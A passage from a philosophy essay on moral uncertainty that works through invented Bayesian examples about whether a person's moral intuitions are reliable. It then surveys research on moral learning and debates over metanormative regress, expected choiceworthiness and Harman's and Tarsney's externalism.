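The approach also explains why simplicity can count in a theory's favour. Any straight line is a quadratic curve whose squared term is zero, so the quadratic family can always fit the data at least as well. But that family also contains many curves that fit badly, and the data's support for the family is an average over all its curves. With only a few data points, the straight-line family therefore ends up with higher credence, even if the two families start out equal. Quadratics can overtake it once enough points fall on a bend. The explanation fails if the scientist's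 prior credences within the quadratic family already favour the curves that happen to fit.

Something similar may apply in ethics, where MacAskill and his co-authors say we must weigh simplicity against intuitive plausibility. Suppose a rival to Singer's principle has adjustable clauses about distance, the number of other helpers and personal encounters. The rival can match almost any set of verdicts, so matching Ana's is weaker evidence for it than it would be for Singer's principle. Henderson and her co-authors do not discuss ethics, and someone who agrees with Singer that ordinary verdicts are not evidence would reject the comparison.

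Another difference is that Ana could not check her model against a known answer. In one of the researchers' simulations, the data came from a cubic curve, which belongs to the family built from powers of x. The wave family had more support when there were few data points, and it fell behind only as points accumulated. The researchers could see that the early result was wrong because they had chosen the curve themselves.

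### Ana's model

The following example is invented and uses new numbers. Ana again starts with a credence of 0.5 that distance matters. She has a credence of 0.8 that her judgements about cases are reliable, meaning right 90 per cent of the time, and 0.2 that they are uninformative, meaning right only half the time. She treats whether distance matters and whether her judgements are reliable as independent questions, so she multiplies her credences to get her credence in each combination of answers.

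Ana then considers a pair of cases and judges that distance matters.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Probability of this judgement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance matters, judgements reliable | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Distance matters, judgements uninformative | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Distance does not matter, judgements reliable | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Distance does not matter, judgements uninformative | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

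The products add up to 0.50. Ana's new credence that distance matters is (0.36 + 0.05) ÷ 0.50 = 0.82. Her new credence that her judgements are reliable is (0.36 + 0.04) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80, the same as before. This is because she did not know the right answer, so to her a reliable judge and an uninformative one were each equally likely to favour either side.

But her two questions are no longer independent. If distance matters, the probability that she is reliable is now 0.36 ÷ 0.41, or 0.88. If it does not, the probability is 0.04 ÷ 0.09, or 0.44. So if one of Singer's arguments then made her certain that distance is irrelevant, her trust in her judgements would fall from 0.80 to 0.44.

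Evidence about reliability can also change credence in a moral claim. Suppose that after making her one judgement, Ana reads a finding about order effects that she thinks is four times as probable if her judgements are uninformative as if they are reliable. She multiplies the two "uninformative" products by four, making each 0.20 and the total 0.80. Her credence in her reliability drops to 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.50. Her credence that distance matters also drops, from 0.82 to (0.36 + 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.70.

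Now suppose that instead Ana starts again and considers four pairs of cases. Two of her judgements favour distance and two go against it. If she is reliable, two of the four must be right and two wrong whatever the truth about distance, so the probability of this sequence is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0081. If she is uninformative, it is 0.5 multiplied by itself four times, or 0.0625. Her credence that she is reliable is now

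(0.8 × 0.0081) ÷ (0.8 × 0.0081 + 0.2 × 0.0625) = 0.00648 ÷ 0.01898, or about 0.34.

Her credence that distance matters is still 0.50, but the exercise has given her a strong reason to change how she reasons about distance. She would miss this if she looked only at that number.

So a single model can represent both of Ana's doubts, at least when her doubt about method is about how accurate her judgements are. The calculation assumes that her judgements are independent of one another, given the truth about distance and her reliability. But four judgements made in one evening may all reflect the same mood, in which case they should have less weight than they do in the calculation.

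### When agreement is not enough

If all four judgements had favoured distance, Ana's credence that distance matters would have risen to 0.98, and her credence in her own reliability to 0.95. This looks too easy, because she would have become more confident in her judgements just by finding that they agree with one another. They might agree because the same thing influences them all, such as faraway people being less vivid to her.

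She can add this possibility as a third hypothesis. If her judgements are biased, they favour distance 90 per cent of the time, whether or not distance matters. Let her starting credences be 0.6 that she is reliable, 0.2 that she is uninformative and 0.2 that she is biased. After n judgements that all favour distance, her credence that distance matters is

(0.8 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ) ÷ (0.9ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.6 × 0.1ⁿ).

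As n grows, 0.5ⁿ and 0.1ⁿ become negligible next to 0.9ⁿ, and the result approaches 0.8 from below.

| Judgements, all favouring distance | Credence that distance matters, no bias hypothesis | Credence that distance matters, with bias hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | just below 0.80 |

Ana's credence that distance matters will not rise above 0.8, however many agreeing judgements she makes. If distance matters, a reliable Ana and a biased Ana would make the same judgements with the same probabilities, so she cannot learn which she is from more judgements of this kind. Her credence that she is biased rises towards 0.4, because a biased Ana would produce this run whatever the truth, while a reliable Ana would produce it only if distance matters.

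A judgement against distance would be more informative. If her first judgement goes that way, her credence that distance matters falls from 0.5 to 0.21, and her credence that she is biased falls from 0.2 to about 0.05. People often reason like this about witnesses, giving more weight to what a witness says against her own side.

The ceiling of 0.8 comes from Ana's starting credences. Somebody who started with 0.4 for reliable and 0.4 for biased would never get above 0.67 on the same evidence. These two people could still disagree however many judgements they compared, even though Bayesians often say that differences in starting credences stop mattering as evidence accumulates. The ceiling also depends on giving the reliable and biased hypotheses the same figure of 90 per cent. If biased judgements favoured distance 95 per cent of the time, a long enough unanimous run would bring Ana back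 to 0.5, because bias would explain so much agreement better than reliability would. With a figure of 80 per cent, such a run would eventually make her almost certain that distance matters. She is unlikely to know her biases that precisely. To make progress, she needs another kind of evidence, such as evidence about where her judgements come from.

### How people learn moral rules

Most people judge it worse to cause harm than to allow it. Some psychologists attribute distinctions like this to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people could learn such distinctions from examples using the "size principle", which also helps explain how children learn words.

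Under this principle, examples support the narrowest hypothesis that covers them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child is unsure whether a rule forbids only ten ways of causing damage or also ten ways of letting it happen. If her examples are a random sample of violations, each example has a 1/10 chance of being any particular way of causing damage on the narrow reading, and a 1/20 chance on the wide one. Three examples of causing damage therefore favour the narrow reading by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Without being told, she infers that allowing damage is permitted because no such cases appear among the violations.

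In the experiments, participants saw examples of violations and then classified new cases. According to a blog post on the work, *Learning social rules* (2016), participants who had seen someone do something that caused a bad outcome extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent an outcome.

*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough to produce this pattern. On the invented numbers above, one example would favour the narrow reading by a factor of only two, so the participants probably already expected rules to be about acts. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this expectation is an overhypothesis like the one about bags, though it could instead be innate. On their account, most of the rules people learn are about acts, so they come to expect the same of the next one. The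 paper reports three studies of whether people form such overhypotheses about rules. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has criticised research on moral learning more generally for leaning towards innate explanations.

If Ana learned her morality this way, that might partly explain why ignoring the charity's letter does not seem wrong to her, since ignoring a letter is not an act that harms anyone. It can't be the whole explanation, because walking past the pond would also be an omission, and she is sure that would be wrong.

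In *Rational Rules*, Nichols argues that parts of our moral system have "rational credentials" because we acquire them by rational inference. He also argues that some central moral rules are rational in a second sense, because they help us reach common goals. Neither kind of rationality makes a rule true. The participants were inferring what a rule forbids, which people can do correctly even when the rule is bad. A child in a slaveholding society who inferred its rules from its punishments might reason flawlessly and still conclude that helping a runaway is wrong.

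*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, an article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, makes the related point that philosophers who use an intuition as evidence must still give a reason for thinking it trustworthy, even if a sophisticated learning system produced it. In Ana's model, a good learning process would justify a high credence in "reliable" only if the examples she learned from were a good guide to right and wrong.

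### Moral change in a simulated society

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a hierarchical model in which learners work out what other people value and then set their own values. In their simulations, a moral theory is a set of weights on six principles, which give a person reason to care about herself, her kin, her own group, everyone, people she has a give-and-take relationship with, and members of a wider cooperative community. How much she values someone is the sum of the weights of the principles that apply to that person, plus any special attachment.

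The simulated society had 20 agents in two groups. Learners watched agents decide whether to give up some of their own welfare for another agent, or which of two others should benefit. The learners inferred each agent's weights by conditionalising on up to 2,000 of these decisions. They mostly saw their own kin and group, so they learned those agents' values quickly and remained less sure about outsiders. They could still make good guesses about agents they had rarely seen, because they assumed that members of a group have similar values.

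The learners set their own values in a further step, which was not Bayesian. They moved their weights closer to those of the people they valued, starting with a caregiver. They also adjusted their weights to reduce any gap between how much their principles implied they should value a person and how much they actually did. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this second adjustment to reflective equilibrium. Something similar might happen to Ana during her month abroad, if her new friendships led her to give more weight to strangers in general.

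The researchers started with a society whose members cared mainly about kin and group, and let some agents in each generation form an attachment to a randomly chosen agent. When 5 per cent did so, values changed very little. At 15 per cent, the society moved completely to impartial values, but only after many generations. At 25 per cent, impartial values predominated after three generations. When agents instead formed attachments to those they met most often, who were usually from their own group, impartial values took about ten generations to overtake parochial ones, even at the 25 per cent rate. Without the second adjustment, new attachments made almost no difference, whatever the rate.

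These results come from simulated agents, not human participants, and the researchers describe many of their mathematical choices as provisional. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) later used a similar approach to learn from people's moral judgements for use in autonomous vehicles. The simulations show how friendship could widen a society's moral concern and how segregation could slow this. But the same adjustment works in reverse. When a learner with impartial values came to hate one member of her own group, she ended up giving weight only to kin and direct reciprocity. Nothing in the model makes one change a correction and the other a mistake, though many readers will think that the first learner improved and the second got worse.

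The learners also never question the two adjustments. A learner can come to reject her caregiver's values, but she cannot ask whether a caregiver is a good person to learn values from. In Ana's model, by contrast, the source's reliability is one of the things in doubt.

### What stays fixed

Every hierarchical model has a top layer, whose starting credences have to come from outside the model. Kemp and his co-authors say that modellers should ideally keep adding layers until the top one is so simple or general that it could plausibly be innate. That may be a good aim for psychologists explaining how children learn, but Ana wants to know what she ought to believe, and a simple, innate expectation could still be a prejudice. She could add a layer about how much credence to give the bias hypothesis, but she would need starting credences for that layer too.

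Henderson and her co-authors write that the probabilities connecting one layer to the next also stay fixed. In Ana's model, these include the 90 per cent accuracy of a reliable judge. She can lower her credence that she is reliable, but nothing she observes will change the accuracy that defines a reliable judge.

A model can cover hypotheses that nobody has listed, because a higher hypothesis can generate lower ones. In an example from Henderson and her co-authors, a general theory allows behaviours to cause diseases and diseases to cause symptoms, but rules out a direct link from working in a factory to chest pain. If factory workers have chest pain that no known disease explains, the model can therefore assign a high probability to a new disease. Ana might similarly start with the general idea that some relation between helper and victim strengthens the duty to help. Her model would then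 already cover her friend's suggestion about personal encounters, and she could conditionalise after all.

However, this helps only with ideas that her recipe can produce. Henderson and her co-authors borrow John Earman's distinction between weak revolutions, in which the new theory was implicit in the old space of possibilities, and strong ones, in which it was not. Their models handle only the weak kind. They suspect that purely strong revolutions are rare in science, since earlier frameworks usually guide even radical changes. Any that did occur would be cases of awareness growth that conditionalising could not produce. The updating rule also stays outside the model because, as Achilles discovered, a rule added as a premise still needs another rule to apply it.

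Philosophers also disagree about what should count as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes a dispute between those who derive moral principles a priori, without appealing to facts about human psychology, and those who see ethics as a study of human flourishing that such facts can inform. The first group could accept all the arithmetic in Ana's example but deny that her reactions count as evidence.

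Other people's opinions raise the same difficulty. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people treat consensus on a moral claim as evidence that the claim is true universally rather than only relative to a group. But a consensus may only reflect whom one has asked. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said that if the Greeks had not heard of Egyptians marrying their sisters, they would have wrongly claimed that everyone agrees it is forbidden. If Ana asks ten friends about the distant child and they all feel free to keep the money, she has to judge how likely they would be to feel that way if distance does not matter. If she thinks a shared upbringing would have made them say so anyway, their agreement gives her little more evidence about distance than her own reaction did.

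## Choosing when unsure how to handle moral uncertainty

Ana may have to act before she has settled whether distance matters. Suppose she has promised to take her niece to the theatre, the tickets cost as much as the charity is asking for, and she cannot afford both. She has a credence of 0.6 that distance lessens the duty to help enough for the promise to come first, and 0.4 that distance is irrelevant, in which case a child's life clearly outweighs an evening out. To decide how to act on these credences, she needs a metanormative theory, and the available ones conflict.

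### My Favourite Theory and expected choiceworthiness

The simplest method is My Favourite Theory, under which people should do what the most probable moral theory permits. The view Ana finds more probable favours keeping her promise, so under this method she should keep it.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness, at least when the theories' verdicts fit on a common scale. To find the expected choiceworthiness of an option A, we multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory and add up the results:

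EC(A) = Cr(T₁) × CW₁(A) + Cr(T₂) × CW₂(A) + ...

Here are some invented numbers for Ana, with 0 for a permissible option and negative numbers for wrongs.

| Option | Distance matters (0.6) | Distance is irrelevant (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0 | −100 | −40 |
| Give to the charity | −5 | 0 | −3 |

By this rule, Ana should give the money to the charity. She should give it to the theatre only if her credence that distance matters is above 0.95. The calculation assumes that letting the child die is twenty times as bad on one view as breaking the promise is on the other. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such comparisons often make sense. My Favourite Theory is attractive partly because it doesn't need them.

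My Favourite Theory tells an agent to follow the moral theory in which she has the most credence, so its advice depends on how we count theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which permits killing one person to save ten, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and gives each 0.3. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite, so the rule's advice is reversed, although she has learned nothing about killing. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, propose counting two theories as one if the agent is certain that they will never differ about a choice she faces. But this results in a very large number of theories. Someone might have a credence of 0.98 in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off,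 but spread it evenly over 98 versions. If she gave utilitarianism the remaining 0.02, she would have to follow utilitarianism, because each version of prioritarianism would have only 0.01.

A variant called My Favourite Option avoids this problem by choosing whichever option is most likely to be permissible, but neither rule accounts for how wrong an option would be. In another of their cases, Susan must decide how to use a drug that could help a human and a chimpanzee, and she is evenly split on whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both. Both rules forbid splitting it, but most people would think splitting it is the sensible choice.

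MacAskill and colleagues also argue that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, for which expected value is the standard approach. Moral truths are necessary, but that need not prevent this. The thousandth decimal digit of π could not have been different either, yet someone who has not worked it out can still sensibly bet on it.

### Doubt about the rule itself

Suppose Ana finds these arguments fairly good but still leans towards My Favourite Theory, with a credence of 0.6 in it and 0.4 in maximising expected choiceworthiness. She now needs a rule for choosing when she is unsure which of these two rules to follow. In *Metanormative Regress* (2024), Christian Tarsney sorts norms into orders according to which beliefs they take into account. A first-order norm takes into account only a person's beliefs about non-moral facts. A second-order norm adds her beliefs about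 what morality requires, and a third-order norm adds her beliefs about second-order norms.

The obvious candidates for a third-order norm are the same two rules. If Ana follows her favourite second-order rule, she should keep the promise. If she averages the two rules' scores, weighted by her credence in each, keeping the promise scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × −40 = −16 and giving scores 0.6 × −5 + 0.4 × −3 = −4.2, so she should give. To choose between these two approaches, she needs a fourth-order norm. The table continues the calculation, assuming that she has the same credences in the two rules at every order.

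| Order | Favourite: promise | Favourite: give | Expected: promise | Expected: give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −5 | −40 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | −5 | −16 | −4.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −5 | −6.4 | −4.68 |
| 5 | 0 | −5 | −2.56 | −4.87 |

From the fifth order on, both rules favour the promise. Ana would have reached a different result if she had leaned the other way. If her credences varied from one order to the next, the rules might never agree.

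In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Sepielli imagines you asking a philosopher called Tim what to do when unsure about morality. Tim recommends a rule, but you are unsure about that too. If he insists that you follow it anyway, he might as well have insisted at the start that you follow morality. If he offers a second rule for people who doubt the first, the two may conflict, and you can ask which to obey.

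MacAskill and colleagues think the regress is less threatening than it looks. Even if a person can be uncertain at any given order, it doesn't follow that she can be uncertain at all of them at once. People have limited minds and struggle even to understand what fourth-order uncertainty would be. MacAskill and colleagues sketch a rule on which a person follows the correct theory at the lowest order where she has no uncertainty, perhaps because she has never considered the question. This would give everyone an answer, but Ana's could depend on how many orders she happened to have considered. They also acknowledge that their rule applies to people who doubt it, and say that any rule must do the same.

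### Trammell's convergence result

A more ambitious reply is that someone can be uncertain at every order and still have a definite answer. Tarsney considers Trammell (2021) the most promising attempt to show this.

Trammell starts with a finite set of acts, each with a degree of choiceworthiness in each possible state of the world. He wants to find each act's subjective choiceworthiness, meaning how choiceworthy it is for an agent given her beliefs and doubts. He treats the sizes of differences in subjective choiceworthiness as meaningful. For a man with a bad back, for example, seeing a good doctor is only a little better than seeing a slightly less competent one, while seeing either is much better than staying at home.

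First-order theories in his model are about how to handle doubt about the world or, in moral cases, about moral theories. (Tarsney would call the latter kind second-order.) Each theory gives an estimate for every act, which is what the act's subjective choiceworthiness would be if the agent knew the theory was correct. Theories at the next order use these estimates and the agent's credences in the theories behind them to produce new estimates, and the process repeats.

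By Trammell's first theorem, every act available to an agent has a definite subjective choiceworthiness if three conditions hold. First, she accepts the dominance principle, which says that an act's subjective choiceworthiness lies strictly between the lowest and highest estimates at any order, unless those are equal. Second, she accepts that the true theory is the same at every order, so she has the same credences in the rival theories at every order. Third, she has positive credence in only finitely many theories, all of them complete and continuous. A theory is complete if it gives an estimate for every act, whatever estimates it receives from below, and continuous if small changes in the estimates it receives make only small changes in the ones it gives.

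This works because each theory must produce an estimate between the lowest and highest it receives, so the range of estimates keeps shrinking. Continuity ensures that the range shrinks to a single point instead of leaving a gap.

In Trammell's example, an act is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The agent divides her credence equally between expected value and a risk-averse rule that averages the expected value and the worst possible value. At the first order, expected value gives 0.5 and the risk-averse rule gives (0.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25. At the second order, she applies both rules to these two estimates, each with probability 0.5. Expected value then gives 0.375, and the risk-averse rule gives (0.375 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.3125.

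| Order | Expected value | Risk-averse rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.34375 | 0.328125 | 0.015625 |

The gap between the two estimates falls to a quarter of its size at each order, so they converge. Let E be the expected value and R the risk-averse estimate. At the next order, E becomes (E + R) ÷ 2 and R becomes (E + 3R) ÷ 4. The new expected value plus twice the new risk-averse estimate is still E + 2R, so this total stays at its starting value of 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1. Three times the value to which both estimates converge must therefore equal 1, so the act's subjective choiceworthiness is 1/3.

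Suppose another act is certain to be worth exactly 1/3. The two acts are then equally good for this agent, but she would never discover this by going up one order at a time, because one estimate always stays above 1/3 and the other below. She needs a proof like the one above. This is a problem for Sepielli's hope that each further step back would permanently rule out some options, until one was left.

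Trammell's second theorem drops continuity and the assumption that the true theory is the same at every order, by allowing orders beyond all the finite ones. If the estimates approach two different limits, theories at the next order can produce new compromises between those limits.

All of this depends on keeping the estimates on one scale. MacAskill described an agent who divides her credence between expected value and a rule that takes square roots before averaging. If she can restate the estimates in new units after each order, the two acts she is comparing can swap scores forever. Trammell replies that she cannot change the units at one order without changing them at all the others. He also considers the square-root rule incoherent as stated, because its verdict can depend on the units.

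### How a small doubt can take over

Some rules do not compromise between the estimates they receive. Minimax, for example, values an act at its worst possible outcome, so its estimate always equals the lowest one it receives. This violates the dominance principle, and Trammell calls such rules "stubborn".

Trammell considers an act that has a 0.99 chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01 chance of being worth 0. At every order, the agent has a credence of 0.99 in expected value and 0.01 in the worst-case rule. The first estimates are 0.99 and 0. At the second order, the worst-case rule still gives 0, while expected value gives 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9801. Because the agent gives the worst-case rule this small weight again at every order, the expected value keeps falling, to about 0.37 by the hundredth order and below 0.0001 by the 917th. The gamble therefore ranks below an act that is certain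 to be worth 0.0001, which Trammell finds deeply counterintuitive. If the agent also has some credence in a rule that values an act at its best possible outcome, her estimates never converge, because the lowest stays at 0 and the highest at 1.

Ana's table works the same way. She has the most credence in My Favourite Theory, so applying it at any order selects it again, while applying her other rule moves the result a little towards My Favourite Theory's answer each time. It is hard to see why she should act entirely on a rule in which she has a credence of 0.6.

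Trammell points out that an agent can have credence in stubborn theories at most of the orders and still reach a definite answer, as long as she keeps coming to orders where every theory she takes seriously compromises. But people who doubt expected value usually have some sympathy for a rule that does not compromise, and they have no obvious reason to lose that sympathy at higher orders. Tarsney adds that many moral theories do not give numerical verdicts, and that an ideal reasoner might have credence in infinitely many norms with no limit on the values they assign. He concludes that the theorems do not solve the regress problem in general.

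### Tarsney's regress argument

Tarsney uses the regress to argue for normative externalism, the view that at least one norm binds agents whatever they believe about it. Internalists think that no norm applies to agents unless they have enough confidence in it, or in what it implies about the choice they face.

His argument concerns "unbounded" agents, who have coherent credences, know every truth of logic and can reason without effort, but have no special insight into which norms are true. The premises, slightly simplified, are as follows.

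(P1) An agent may rationally choose an option only if some true norm permits it and her beliefs make that norm apply to the option.

(P2) Suppose internalism is true, and an unbounded agent has some credence in a rival norm of the same order that forbids the option. Then the option falls outside the true norm's scope unless a true higher-order norm also applies to her and permits the option given her doubt.

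(P3) At every order, a rational agent must have some credence in a norm that forbids the option.

(P4) Unbounded agents can sometimes make a choice while meeting every requirement of rationality.

The first two premises imply that if internalism is true, an agent with doubts at the first ten orders needs a norm at some higher order about which she has no such doubt. The third implies that she will never find one. So internalism implies that a perfectly rational agent may never choose anything, which contradicts the fourth premise. Tarsney concludes that internalism is false.

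P1 is nearly trivial, and P4 is hard to deny. Tarsney defends P2 with the idea that motivates internalism, which is that we cannot guide ourselves by a norm we doubt without taking the doubt into account. For P3, he argues that even physicists are not certain of their theories, and we have much less to go on in assessing norms than they have in assessing theories. If P3 still seems too strong, he could say instead that uncertainty at every order is usually permissible, and that permissible uncertainty should not leave someone with no rational option.

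Real people have limited powers of reasoning, and MacAskill and his co-authors could repeat that human doubts run out. Tarsney replies that people try to approximate the choices they would make if those powers were unlimited. It would be strange if internalism, which demands more deliberation, were true only of those less able to deliberate. This seems right to me about the ideal, but it leaves open what a tired person may reasonably do.

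### Ways to escape the regress

An internalist can attack P3 with convergence results like Trammell's, or attack P2 as Sepielli does in The Philosophers' Magazine. Sepielli distinguishes conscious uncertainty, which involves a feeling of directionlessness, from dispositional uncertainty, which he has about anything he wouldn't bet his life on. His uncertainty about the strings of a guitar is only dispositional, so he can simply play a chord, whereas on a banjo he has to try. He thinks people need a rule only for conscious uncertainty, which usually stops after an order or two.

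Sepielli himself finds this unsatisfying. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a medicine is safe for your child, hears "Eye of the Tiger" on the hospital radio, feels a surge of confidence and writes the prescription. You would find this no more comforting than if she had written it while still unsure. He concludes that going up an order postpones recklessness without eliminating it. Going up an order is still worth doing, because a person who does so at least gives some weight to each rule she finds plausible.

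Tarsney lists four other responses, which he does not find promising but does not examine in detail. An internalist could say that a norm applies once your credence in it is high enough, or once your credence in its rivals is negligible. She could say that rationality requires certainty about the true norms of rationality, so anyone with doubts has already made a mistake. Or she could accept that even ideal reasoners never fully meet the demands of rationality.

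Finally, Ana could deny that rationality requires any one thing overall. Tarsney suggests that Sepielli (2014), in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You...*, may hold such a view, with separate orders of rationality that can conflict. Ana might be second-order required to give and third-order required to keep her promise, with nothing to settle what she should do overall. This view is consistent, but Ana can't meet both requirements because she has only one sum of money to spend.

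### The enkratic principle

Externalists need only one norm that applies regardless of belief. Tarsney chooses the enkratic principle, which in its simplest form says that if you believe you ought to choose an option, rationality requires you to choose it. To cover people who are unsure what they ought to do, he uses a more general version, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. (He is inclined to prefer a different general version himself, but uses this one because it is familiar.)

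On this view, what Ana should do depends on her moral credences but not on her doubts about the rule. She should give the money to the charity, even though she has a credence of 0.6 in My Favourite Theory, the same credence that led her to keep her promise in the repeated calculation.

Tarsney argues that it isn't arbitrary to take moral doubt into account while ignoring doubt about how to handle it. On this view, practical rationality consists in responding well to what you believe about your objective reasons, the considerations that really count for or against an option. Ana's credence that a distant child matters as much as a near one is a belief about such a reason. Her opinion of My Favourite Theory is about which choices are rational, and it gives her no new reason to go to the theatre. She might also think that being rational is valuable in itself, but that would be a separate belief.

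Tarsney has a second argument against internalism that does not involve a regress. Any general theory of rationality applies to everyone, including people who reject it. To avoid this, an internalist would have to say that people can't be wrong about what is rational for them. Suppose you can be required to do something only if your credence that you are required to is at least 0.5. If your credence is 0.47, you could then infer with certainty that you are not required to do it, which seems far too easy. And if having a belief about rationality were enough to make it true, it would be unclear what the belief was about.

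### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

If one norm can apply to people who doubt it, perhaps moral norms can do so directly. First-order externalists, including Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, think that what you should do depends on the true morality and the facts as you see them, not on your moral beliefs. Their view therefore needs no hierarchy of norms for handling moral uncertainty. If distance is morally irrelevant, Ana should give the money, regardless of her credence of 0.6.

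Elizabeth Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) makes a powerful case that a person's moral uncertainty is usually irrelevant to how they should act. (She is not the Harman who wrote *Change in View*.) In her example, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He then hears speeches claiming that it is gravely wrong to teach a woman to drive, and comes to give this claim a credence of 0.1. If teaching Sue would be more than nine times as bad if the claim is true as breaking the promise would be if it is false, Bob maximises expected choiceworthiness by refusing. Harman thinks that he should teach her, and that Sue could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew he was only being cautious.

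Harman's main argument is about blame. If people should act on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a terrible moral view does what she should when she follows it, and is not to blame. But Max, who sincerely believes that loyalty to his Mafia family requires him to kill innocent people, seems clearly blameworthy. A defender of moral uncertainty might compare him with Anne, who gives her husband poison because she has every reason to think it is medicine. Harman replies that Max, unlike Anne, knows what he is doing to his victims, and that knowing he is killing innocent people is enough to make him blameworthy.

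Harman can also explain why caution often looks right. Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90 per cent sure that he ought to beat slaves who disobey, and 10 per cent sure that it is deeply wrong. Clearly he should not beat them. A defender of expected choiceworthiness would say this is because he risks doing something terrible, but Harman says Bernard should refrain because he knows he would be beating captive people.

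Weatherson adds that caring about avoiding wrongdoing as such is a kind of fetishism, since good people care about things like honesty and the welfare of others. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can care about both. They also note that Weatherson accepts that people may be moved by the risk of being cowardly or free riding. Someone unsure whether kindness matters more than honesty still has to decide what to do, and can do so without thinking about rightness in general.

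MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone does not excuse anyone from blame, but they would excuse a person like Susan, who has considered all the available evidence and arguments and done her best. They also distinguish how well someone's choices fit her beliefs from whether those beliefs are true, so we can say both that Max acts consistently and that he does something terrible. Harman would answer that how well Max's actions fit his own moral views is not an interesting question about what he should do.

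According to MacAskill and colleagues, Sepielli's *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* argues for using the credences a person ought to have, given her evidence, instead of those she actually has. This helps in Bob's case if the speeches gave him no good reason to change his mind. It helps less if someone could be justified in believing a terrible view because people she trusts taught it to her. Harman thinks she would still be to blame for acting on it.

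Tarsney finds a different objection to first-order externalism almost decisive. In a case from Abelard Podgorski, you have equal credence in two moral theories and must choose between a safe option, worth 0 on both theories, and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. On the first theory, the first outcome is worth 1 and the second is worth −2. On the second theory, these values are reversed. The gamble has an expected value of −0.5 on either theory, so first-order externalism requires you to take the safe option whichever theory is true. Suppose you also know that the first outcome will occur if and only if the first theory is true. The gamble is then certain to be worth 1, so first-order externalism requires you to choose an option that you correctly believe is worse. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the right answer, because the expectation is taken over theories and outcomes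 jointly.

The connection between theory and outcome in this case is artificial, and Tarsney notes that Robinson (2022) disagrees about what the case shows. But the case is still a serious problem for the claim that moral credences never matter in their own right. It gives much weaker support to the claim that Bob should let a few speeches outweigh his promise, because someone could accept that we should never choose what we correctly believe to be worse and still doubt that small credences in extreme views deserve the weight that expected choiceworthiness gives them.

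### Where the credences come from

These rules specify how a person should act given her credences. MacAskill and his co-authors say little about which credences people should have in moral theories, beyond arguing that they should not be too confident. But Ana's choice can depend on her credences. Suppose she has made five judgements about pairs of cases, all suggesting that distance matters. In the earlier model without the bias hypothesis, her credence that distance matters is 0.99. With the values in the first table of this section, keeping the promise scores about −1 and giving scores about −5, so she should go to the theatre. If she allows for the possibility that her judgements are biased, her credence is only 0.79. Keeping the promise then scores −21 and giving scores about −4, so she should give. She uses the same rule both times, but her choice changes because she interprets her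 judgements differently.

A higher-order norm of this kind would not help her with that. It takes verdicts about acts, along with her credences in the rules behind them, and produces another verdict about acts. She could use it to decide whether an evening spent thinking about bias would be worthwhile, since thinking is also an act, but not to decide what to conclude about bias.

In one of Harman's examples, Mary mistakes a bad way of reasoning for a good one and sees that it would lead her to a particular conclusion. Harman thinks Mary still should not believe the conclusion, because her evidence does not support it. In another example, George reasons well, but someone he respects tells him that this kind of reasoning is bad, and he comes to give that claim a credence of 0.1. Harman finds it plausible, though not certain, that George should become less confident in his conclusion. If Harman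 is right about both cases, people's opinions of their methods can affect what they should believe without settling it. Harman adds that belief and action may differ here, so one could accept that George's doubt matters and still deny that Bob's does.

Ana's doubts about her reactions also matter for choosing between the two rules. Much of the case against My Favourite Theory comes from examples like Susan's, where the rule's advice seems wrong. If Ana stops trusting reactions to single cases, she loses some of her reason to prefer expected choiceworthiness, and she may have to change her credences in the two rules as well as her credence about distance.

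## Whether a method can justify its own revision

If Ana lost trust in her reactions, she would have to revise many of her beliefs at once. The best-known method for doing this is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Many of its defenders would apply it to ways of reasoning as well as to moral claims. Ana could then use it to decide whether to keep trusting her reactions, but someone could ask why she should trust reflective equilibrium.

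### Ana looks for an equilibrium

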